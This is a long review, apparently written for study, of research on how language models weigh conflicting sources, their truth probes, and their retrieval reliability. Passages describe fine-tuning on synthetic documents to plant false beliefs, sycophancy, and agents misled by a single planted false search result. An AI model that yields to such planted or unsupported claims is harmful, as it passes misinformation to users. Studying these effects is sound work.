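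The bigger difference is that truth discovery methods can check for copying, while ordinary training has no step for this. The nine biographies that supported newspaper A were nine wordings of one set of facts. On the web, such texts could easily be rewrites of a single press release, and should then count about once. The vote would be one against one, and A would deserve no more trust than B. The experiment never set independent reports against rewrites, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes them. But the rewordings were enough to create a preference, and MinHash deduplication would have missed most of them.

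In the same way, a popular misconception could make a model learn more from sites that repeat it and less from sites that correct it. The model could then also miss facts on other subjects from the sites that correct it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this danger, and mention that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings might gain false support.

Models follow a majority even when sources are unnamed. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on math problems with contradictory solutions, where all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule. When 60 percent of the solutions used the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent used it, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs. Rating sources by their agreement with such a corpus would favor those that used the false rule.

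### Later tests

More recent experiments with larger models have been less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that all supported one false claim, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. They cite implicit meta-learning as a reason to expect that credible-looking documents would work better. They tested this by rewriting the documents to mention well-known people and institutions, plausible invented ones, or none. The three versions changed the model's beliefs about equally. It mattered more whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

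If pretraining had taught the model to learn more from reputable institutions, their names should have helped. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models favor government and newspaper sources over social media when a prompt contains conflicting claims, so models do recognize such differences when reading. However, the test with artificial documents may have been too easy to reveal a difference in learning, because all the documents agreed and there were enough of them for the model to learn the claims without famous names. By contrast, the two 2024 experiments used only a handful of texts per fact, and Li and colleagues also used sources that contradicted each other.

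Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false belief on some tests, though Slocum and colleagues could not tell why. The preference for formal text could explain it, but the rewritten documents were also more generic, and one of the tests used highly technical passages.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that models fine-tuned on documents that flag a claim as false come to treat the claim as true. According to the Ars Technica article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this also happened when the documents were attributed to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Including the correct fact in the documents helped more, but the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9 percent of the time on average. These results are compatible with the experiment with random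 tags, where the model learned that a tag was unreliable from its failure to predict other text. They suggest that telling a model a source is unreliable is a poor substitute for that kind of evidence.

Results with invented biographies also may not apply to real disagreements. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained four models on conflicting facts and looked for the parts of each model that determine which version it gives. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers replaced the activity of one layer with that of a model trained on only one version of the facts. This switched the answer to that version for 62 percent of invented biographies but only 43 percent of conflicts about real subjects. In two of the other models, the rate for real subjects was less than half the rate for invented biographies. The study did not compare sources, but it suggests that models may handle real conflicts differently from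 invented ones.

Three research groups, using several kinds of models, have found evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to favor a source with a better record. It is still a hypothesis that pretraining does this with real websites. Li and colleagues did not run a pretraining experiment because of the cost, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues name realistic training data as the next step.

Such an experiment could add two invented websites to a pretraining corpus. The first would agree with other pages more often than the second. Late in training, the sites would make conflicting claims about new subjects, and the researchers would check which claims the model absorbed. They could then repeat the experiment with rewrites of a single article as the only pages that support the first site. If the model favored that site just as much, it would have learned to reward repetition. A third version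 could make the second site correct, with evidence for its claims elsewhere in the corpus, to test whether the model can learn to favor a source that most pages contradict.

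## How trained models weigh named sources

Testing a finished model takes much less compute than running a pretraining experiment. Researchers put conflicting claims from named sources in the prompt and record which claim the model's answer agrees with. These tests can show whether the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones and gives each about the right weight, but not how it learned to do so.

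### Institutions and individuals

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt held two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables gave different values for one attribute, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one of the values. The tables' sources were also invented, and included newspapers and government agencies in fictional places, random usernames and ordinary personal names. The models couldn't know anything about these particular sources, so any preference had to come from the type of source.

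The preference score is the change in an answer's probability when the sources are added. Suppose a model assigns one of two birth dates a probability of 50 percent without sources. If that probability rises to 65 percent when a government agency supports the date and a social media user supports the other one, the preference score for the agency is 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favored claims with a source over claims without one. Their combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, so these preferences are a reason to doubt that the ranking reflects reliability.

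Asking a model which sources it finds credible is a poor substitute for this test. In 38 of 195 comparisons, models named one source as more credible but significantly favored the other when the two made conflicting claims.

### Repetition

Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three layouts:

| Support for the users' claim | Average change in preference |
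|---|---|
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

In the first two layouts, every model switched to the users' claim. In the third, the models kept to the agency's claim, although the evidence was the same as in the second. The models therefore responded much more to how often the text appeared than to how many sources supported the claim.

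Siding with two users against an agency can be reasonable. With ten possible wrong values, ACCU gives two independent users, each with a reliability of 0.6, a combined weight of 5.4, compared with 4.5 for an agency with a reliability of 0.9. But the two users get that weight in either layout, and one user who repeats a claim gets only 2.7.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repeated claims weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without it. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government claim from 45.9 to 9.6 points. It also reduced the model's ordinary preference for the government claim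 from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The repeated tables were identical, so it's unclear whether the training would help against reworded copies, which are harder to recognize.

### What a stated accuracy should do

A model can rank sources correctly and still give them the wrong weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this by telling models how accurate a source was and comparing their answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

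Suppose a model gives the four options of a question, A to D, probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A predictor then chooses C. According to the prompt, the predictor is right 75 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The probability that it chooses C is therefore 0.75 if C is correct and 0.25/3, or about 0.083, if another option is correct. Since the choice is nine times as likely when C is correct as when it is wrong, the odds of C should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69 percent.

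For a stated accuracy r, the logarithm of the odds should change by

ln [ 3r / (1 − r) ]

At an accuracy of r = 0.25, the predictor does no better than chance, so the probability of C should stay at 20 percent after it picks C. At 5 percent accuracy, that pick is evidence against C, whose probability should fall to about 4 percent, and at zero accuracy the pick rules C out.

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B on 200 questions each, sampling many answers to estimate how often each model chose the suggested option with and without the hint. The table gives the average change in log-odds:

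| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | +∞ | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Both models moved toward the suggested option even when the predictor was guessing or always wrong. In the example above, Qwen's average change at 25 percent accuracy would raise C from 20 to 79 percent. Qwen's change is almost exactly right at 95 percent accuracy, but only because it is large at every accuracy level, so a test that used only a highly accurate source would have made Qwen look well calibrated.

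The models could use negative evidence when the prompt stated it directly. A professor's opinion that the answer was *not* a certain option lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from a source's low accuracy that its suggestion counted against the suggested option.

Descriptions in words had more effect than percentages. A suggestion from "my dog" raised the log-odds by more than 2 in both models, and one from a professor by more than 3. A suggestion from a "malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by about 0.44. When the hint came in a retrieved web page, a warning not to rely on the page reduced its effect by 1 to 2 but left it clearly positive. Both models are very small, and Guo and colleagues do not know whether larger ones behave the same way.

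### Yielding to users and learning from sources

Larger models are more likely to accept a false claim when its source's stated accuracy is higher. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on questions they had already answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. When a user and a seemingly more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The study did not compare the size of these changes with what Bayes' rule prescribes, so the models may still have given the sources too much weight.

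Shapira and colleagues were mainly interested in sycophancy, which here means a model's tendency to accept a user's false belief. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, although researchers often explain sycophancy as a learned attempt to please the user. The models also followed other sources, which suggests that sycophancy is partly a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt.

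Making a model less sycophantic could also make it less willing to accept good evidence. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21 percent of cases and a trustworthy source's answer in 27 percent, while Sonnet 5 did so in 78 and 98 percent, respectively. In half of these cases the suggested answer was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus 5 also missed useful corrections by resisting suggestions. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both rates.

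To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. (A weight here is one of the model's parameters, not a source's share of a vote.) Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ on an answer by approximately

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Researchers calculated how removing each weight should change the likelihood of sycophantic answers. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set to zero the 1,000 whose removal should reduce sycophantic answers most. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and with new wording, while general abilities hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer claims from experts, reference works and tools, including claims that would have corrected their mistakes.

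When the researchers instead selected 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the weights selected for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, 70 to 85 percent of the weights matched. The two behaviors therefore share some of their mechanism but probably not all of it, so it may be possible to train a model to resist unsupported claims without making it ignore good sources.

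### Agents that search for themselves

In these tests, the conflicting claims are already in the prompt. An agent that searches the web also has to decide whether to look for a second source. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs with a total of 77 sites and 15,476 articles. They designed 43 percent of the sites to have low credibility and let agents search and read as much as they needed. In one condition, they put a single false article at the top of the first search results.

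When the false article was present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98 to 93 percent, although this was a small sample from one of the webs. GPT-5 hardly searched more, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on repetition, even though several independent articles supported the truth and only one supported the falsehood. Repetition can influence a model only if the repeated claims reach its prompt, and these agents often stopped after a few searches. Besides its rank, the false article had the advantage of being written for that particular question, while no genuine article contained a complete answer. Shah and Ozgur did not test the false article lower in the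 search results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of a convenient answer. GPT-5, the best of the six models they tested, has since had several successors.

Misleading context can make a model answer wrongly even when it knows the correct answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, reduced its accuracy to 33.8 percent. Its answers were more stable when it also answered related questions consistently. So even if weighting a training corpus by reliability gave a model more accurate knowledge, a few sentences in a prompt could still override it.

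### Estimating reliability at answer time

Retrieval systems find documents relevant to a question and put them in a model's prompt. Some now weigh the sources in a separate program instead of leaving this to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the truth discovery loop for this. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately, and these answers serve as the source's claims. The source's weight in the next round is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the share of the source's answers, ignoring "I don't know", that match the winners of the weighted vote.

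To answer a user's question, the program starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it finds four sources with relevant documents. It then takes a weighted vote among their answers.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine simulated sources. Good sources were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

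| Bad sources | Ordinary retrieval | Majority vote | Estimated reliability | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The method did almost as well as one that knew each source's true reliability, even with seven bad sources out of nine. This worked because the bad sources did not agree with one another. Each source had documents on 60 percent of the questions, and a source that was wrong gave one of nine wrong answers at random. With seven bad sources, the correct answer gets 1.5 votes on average, and each wrong answer gets 0.43. If all wrong sources gave the same answer, that answer would average 3.9 votes, and the loop would probably rate the bad sources as the reliable ones.

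Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, fairly close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 obtained from fact-checks. News outlets and fact-checkers had reasons to cover these claims, and Hwang and colleagues expect specialized topics to be harder.

Other systems compare documents directly. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detects conflicts between retrieved documents and scores the credibility of their sources before answering, which improved correctness by 5.3 to 6.1 percent over the best earlier method in its tests. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1, choosing the scores to minimize

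Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over pairs that agree + Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over pairs that conflict

where w is the program's confidence that the pair agrees or conflicts. Agreement alone can't determine these scores. Giving every document 0.5 reduces the sum to zero, and replacing every τ with 1 − τ leaves it unchanged, so true and false can trade places here too. Li and Chen therefore add users' feedback on some of the documents, which then spreads to related ones.

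This improved both retrieval and answers, but the test made it easy to spread feedback across a source's documents. On two of the three datasets, each simulated source contained either only factual documents or only false ones, so a judgment about one document was informative about the rest.

### Pretraining or later training

Schuster and colleagues assume that models learn their preferences among sources from human preferences reflected in the training data. But all 13 of their models had also gone through post-training, which could have taught them to favor official sources. Comparing these models with their base versions, which have had only pretraining, would help separate the two explanations.

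Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared base models with their tuned versions. They told each model false facts, such as London being the capital of France, in 19 ways and tested whether it then agreed. Most base models accepted the false facts at least as often as their tuned versions. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted them 18.1 points more often. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only reason models accept claims in a prompt. The comparison is imperfect, though, because they tested each model only on facts it had already learned, and these differed between versions.

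Averaged over base and tuned models, citing an authority was unusually persuasive and "My brother believes" was unusually unpersuasive. But the comparison between base and tuned models puts both phrasings in one category with hearsay, so it doesn't show whether base models already treat them differently.

Post-training could explain why models give weak sources too much weight. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one useless, and it learned to ignore the useless one. When they then rewarded it equally for following either source, it began to follow the useless one too, though less strongly than the informative one. They didn't have the training records to check whether the same thing had happened to Qwen or Gemma.

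## How a signal for truth can form inside a model

A model's answers show which claim it is more likely to output, but not whether anything inside the model separates true claims from false ones. To find out, researchers look at activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token (5,120 numbers per list in LLaMA-2-13B). A *probe* uses only these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

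As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain, researchers usually read the activation of a statement's last token. Information in these models flows only forward, so in "The earth is round" only the final word's activation can reflect the whole statement. The simplest probes are linear:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is a statement's activation minus the average over all statements, and θ is a list of numbers of the same length that the probe learns. θ·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. We can treat θ as a direction, and θ·x measures how far a statement lies along it. A *truth direction* is one that separates true statements from false ones on many unrelated topics.

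One way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried this and other methods on three LLaMA-2 models, using short, uncontroversial statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

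A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then checked whether the model labeled the statements differently. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it normally does true statements, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements scored 0.85 for switching labels from false to true and 0.97 for switching them from true to false. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52 with the same training statements, although both kinds of probe classified statements about equally well.

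### Why probes fail on the word "not"

Early probes could fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of new statements about science, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53 and 60 percent.

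Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, credit Bürger and colleagues with an explanation, which is that true and false statements separate in two dimensions, not one. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, which *Social Priors* (2026) also uses, a statement's activation is roughly

topic average + τ × G + τ × p × P

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is the general truth direction, and P is a second direction whose sign flips with negation.

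The difference between true and false is then 2(G + P) for affirmative statements and 2(G − P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds G + P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

The probe does worse than chance when P is longer than G, because the gap is then negative, and performs at chance when the two are equally long. Training on both kinds of statement cancels P and leaves G. This account fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles in later layers, and finally aligned.

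Small models may never reach the last stage. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions exist only in more capable models. Once present, the direction can be quite stable. *Social Priors* fitted G once, on Qwen3-32B, and tested it on 200 new statements in 15 models, including fine-tuned versions. In every model, a random true statement scored above a random false one with a probability between 0.94 and 1. This is still too inaccurate for some uses, because with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of cases, the probe typically caught only half of the cases it should have flagged.

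### A persona shared by truthful writers

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, so we need to explain why such a direction exists. One possible explanation is Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn a truthful persona, a shared representation of truthful writers. If they are right, the model should represent the type of writer while it processes a question, before it starts to answer.

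They tested this by asking Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA. They labeled each answer as truthful or not and trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations on the question alone. The probe on the best layer reached an F1 score of about 65 percent. Probes using activations from the instruction before the question, which was always the same, did no better than random guessing. Probes using activations from the end of the answer did only slightly better than those using the question.

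Joshi and colleagues also consider a less interesting explanation for this result. Many of the questions assume something false, and the probe may detect that assumption or the question's style. Differences between topics cannot fully explain the result, because the probe beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories. The result also extends beyond Alpaca. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted errors in six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before the answer began, by averaging the scores of probes from every layer. But a probe could predict errors just by recognizing difficult questions.

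A second experiment changed the model's behavior. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. They also trained it on untruthful answers and, as controls, on equally many questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

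| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The controls rule out practice at answering questions as the cause. Learning the missing facts is also an unlikely cause, since knowing that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer a question about climate. Training on a quarter of the data worked as well as training on all of it, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects a behavior the model already has.

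In the third column, which covers a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, about half the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to contradict the question. The fall to 30.7 percent after untruthful training is harder to dismiss, because the score fell on the second dataset too.

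### Arithmetic with and without a truthful group

To test where a persona could come from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly picked one as correct. Each equation began with a token naming its author.

In one version, two authors used the correct meaning of every operator at least 80 percent of the time, and the other two at most 20 percent. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when there was a truthful group.

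Including a truthful group in the corpus also affected the model's predictions. Four other authors appeared in training with only three of the four operators. With the group, the model predicted right answers on the fourth operator for an author who had been right about the other three, and wrong answers for one who had been wrong about all three. Without the group, it predicted wrong answers on the fourth operator even for the most truthful of these four authors, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about it.

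The experiment shows that grouping authors is enough to produce a signal that generalizes, but nothing in it identifies one group as truthful. In the version with two authors in each group, the training data would be equally plausible if the labels "correct" and "incorrect" were swapped. Truth discovery faces the same symmetry with yes-or-no questions. The model learns that there are two groups, and the probe learns which one is right from the researchers' labels.

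The arithmetic models also seem to compute both the correct and the incorrect answer before outputting one. Probes on the activation just before the answer could read the correct result with 92 to 100 percent accuracy and the incorrect one with 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of author the equation named. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48 percent. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change which answer the model outputs.

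### How inferring truth lowers the loss

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a truth direction can form without the recognizable features of writers that personas rely on. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that detects an error can better predict the next statement.

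In their artificial corpus, each text consists of two subjects and their attributes, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the corpus generator draws both at random from N possible attributes. A single hidden bit, T, represents whether the text is true, and the first half of the text almost always reveals T.

Consider the prediction of the last word. A model that ignores T should give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/N. When N is large, its average loss is approximately

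−ρ log ρ + (1 − ρ) log [N / (1 − ρ)]

A model that uses T has no loss on true texts, because it knows the answer, and a loss of log N on false ones, where it can only guess. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log N. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log (1 − ρ)

The saving is the entropy of T, the average amount of information gained by learning whether a text is true. It is 1 bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80 percent are and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. A model therefore gains less from tracking truth as the share of true texts rises above half.

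### How a single layer can do it

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a transformer with one layer can compute this bit by comparing what the text states with what the model has memorized. After processing the first subject and attribute, the layer adds up four parts. The subject contributes its own representation with a minus sign, and its memorized attribute with a plus sign. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to with a plus sign, and itself with a minus sign. If all four parts have the same size, the sums are

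after "France, Paris": −France + France + Paris − Paris = 0

after "France, Rome": −France + Italy + Paris − Rome

Only a true pair cancels completely. The layer then divides its whole activation by its length, a standard step called normalization. Suppose that the four parts and the part that points to "Tokyo" as the answer for Japan each have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. After a true pair, only the Tokyo part remains, with length 1. After a false pair, the four parts remain as well, so the total length is √5. Normalization then shrinks the Tokyo part to 0.45, and "Paris" remains an equally strong candidate. The model therefore predicts Tokyo more confidently after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a straight boundary can separate true from false only after normalization.

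Training happened in two phases. With 512 subjects and 99 percent true texts, a one-layer model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. A truth direction appeared quite suddenly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or about a million texts. At about the same time, the model's predictions became less confident after a false statement. The delay between memorization and the truth direction grew with the share of true texts, and when every text was true, no direction formed in models whose attention was also trained. Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same phases on English sentences, with one kind of fact at a time.

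Ravfogel and colleagues also tested two predictions on Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. The correct language was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. The researchers then added three times the difference between the average activations of true and false statements to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct language more probable, even after false sentences.

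These results fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. The false sentences all had the same form as the final one, so the model could have copied a pattern of wrong languages without having learned from its corpus that false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues present the one-layer mechanism as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to use exactly the same one.

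### Do false statements cluster?

The hypothesis requires false statements to cluster in real text, and the evidence for this is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 articles with labeled events. They counted 2.09 percent of 71,274 event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false in 0.090 percent of cases, about twice the 0.044 percent expected if they were independent.

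By these figures, one false statement raises the probability that another from the same article is false from 2.1 to 4.3 percent, which helps a model only a little. By the same reasoning as for H(ρ), knowing whether one earlier statement is true would save a model about 0.0003 bits on the next one. If all the statements in an article were true or false together, it would save 0.15 bits, roughly 500 times as much. Many checkable statements on a long page would help more than a single one, but the incentive still appears far weaker in these articles than in the artificial corpus.

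A more serious problem is that the labels, which follow the FactBank scheme, record whether a text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is true. In "The army did not attack the town", the event "attack" is labeled certainly false, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that articles differ in how often they mention events that did not happen (an article about a canceled expedition would mention several), but they don't show that false statements cluster.

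False statements may still cluster by source. Conspiracy sites, for example, usually promote more than one conspiracy theory. To measure the clustering, people would have to check every factual statement in a sample of web pages and count misconceptions separately from random errors. The counts need to be separate because random errors could cluster strongly on carelessly written pages while otherwise accurate pages repeat a popular misconception. The model would then have little reason to treat the misconception as false.

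### When the model has stored two answers

The one-layer mechanism compares each statement with a single memorized value, but the model may have no suitable value for rare facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied when a simple linear map can take a model from a subject to its attribute, much as the one-layer mechanism does. In OLMo-7B, the map worked better for kinds of facts whose subjects and attributes appeared together more often in its pretraining data, with a correlation of 0.82. For stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, the model answered 84 percent of questions correctly, but using the map to change its answers worked only 44 percent of the time. A truth signal that depends on such maps could fail on facts that the model can recall in other ways.

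For disputed facts, the model may have stored two values. *Where Knowledge Collides* examined this with biographies that name two different universities for the same invented person. The researchers translated the activity of each layer of GPT-2 XL into a prediction for the next word and measured how uncertain that prediction was. Models trained on one version or both became steadily more certain up to layer 40 of 48. After that, the model trained on one version kept becoming more certain, while the model trained on both became uncertain again. The conflict therefore appeared only in the last few layers, and the other three models in the study showed a similar pattern.

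The researchers then looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contributed to one version or the other. Strengthening the 30 heads that contributed most to the version the model had not chosen switched its answer in 84 to 99 percent of the invented conflicts, depending on the model. This worked in 48 to 78 percent of conflicts over real disputed or changing facts. Heads that contributed to only one version were also rarer for real conflicts.

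If a general truth signal determined which stored version a model used, some attention heads should matter in most conflicts. The researchers searched for heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts and replaced their activity with that of a model trained on only one version. This switched just 3 to 29 percent of answers about real conflicts. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the answer. However, the search was coarse and left out the layers' other main components, which may store many of the facts.

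The result is compatible with a truth direction, since a model might retrieve whichever answer is stronger and evaluate the truth of a statement only once it is complete. But the one-layer mechanism then has a problem with disputed facts, because either university would match one stored value and conflict with the other. The experiments did not include a truth probe, so they can't show how one would classify the two versions.

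### Likely, widely believed or true

In the one-layer model, "true" means "most frequent". Ravfogel and colleagues scatter the errors at random, so the model always memorizes the correct attribute. If most texts about a subject named the same wrong attribute, the model would memorize that one, and the correct attribute would leave a remainder. A page that corrected a popular misconception would then look false to the model and make it less confident in the page's other statements.

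How often an answer appears in the corpus is different from how probable a particular sentence is. Marks and Tegmark show that truth directions in large models do not merely track sentence probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that states no facts. These probes did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the direction that separates true from false must reflect something besides probability.

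The wording of the statements does not explain the probes' accuracy either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone, using statements about cities and their negations, and tested them on the negated Spanish statements. They were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 96 and 99 percent for the published probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models. However, adding the direction for *likely* text changed the models' true-or-false answers almost as much as adding some truth directions did, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

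Common belief is much harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might have found, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that any training with labels has this problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know. One dataset of scientific facts included the statement that humans have five senses, which is commonly believed but not clearly true. If such a statement is labeled "true", a probe for common belief will score better than a probe for truth.

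Training a probe without labels does not ensure that it detects truth. One method requires only that a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple statements, the probes mostly learned to detect the word "not", and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. Even a better version could not single out truth by consistency alone, because the probability that a statement is true *and* commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false *or* not commonly believed, is also exactly 1.

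A better test uses statements whose truth and plausibility differ. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models obviously true or false examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models alternated between favoring what is true and what sounds true, with no steady improvement. The test measured answers, not activations, but it gives no reason to expect more training text to automatically strengthen a signal for truth over one for plausibility.

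*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe on activations to separate falsehoods that people believed in a past era from falsehoods that people of the time also rejected. The probe found a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction, so a truth probe does not simply detect whether somebody once believed a statement. It could still be detecting what most writers believe today, because modern text mostly rejects these old errors.

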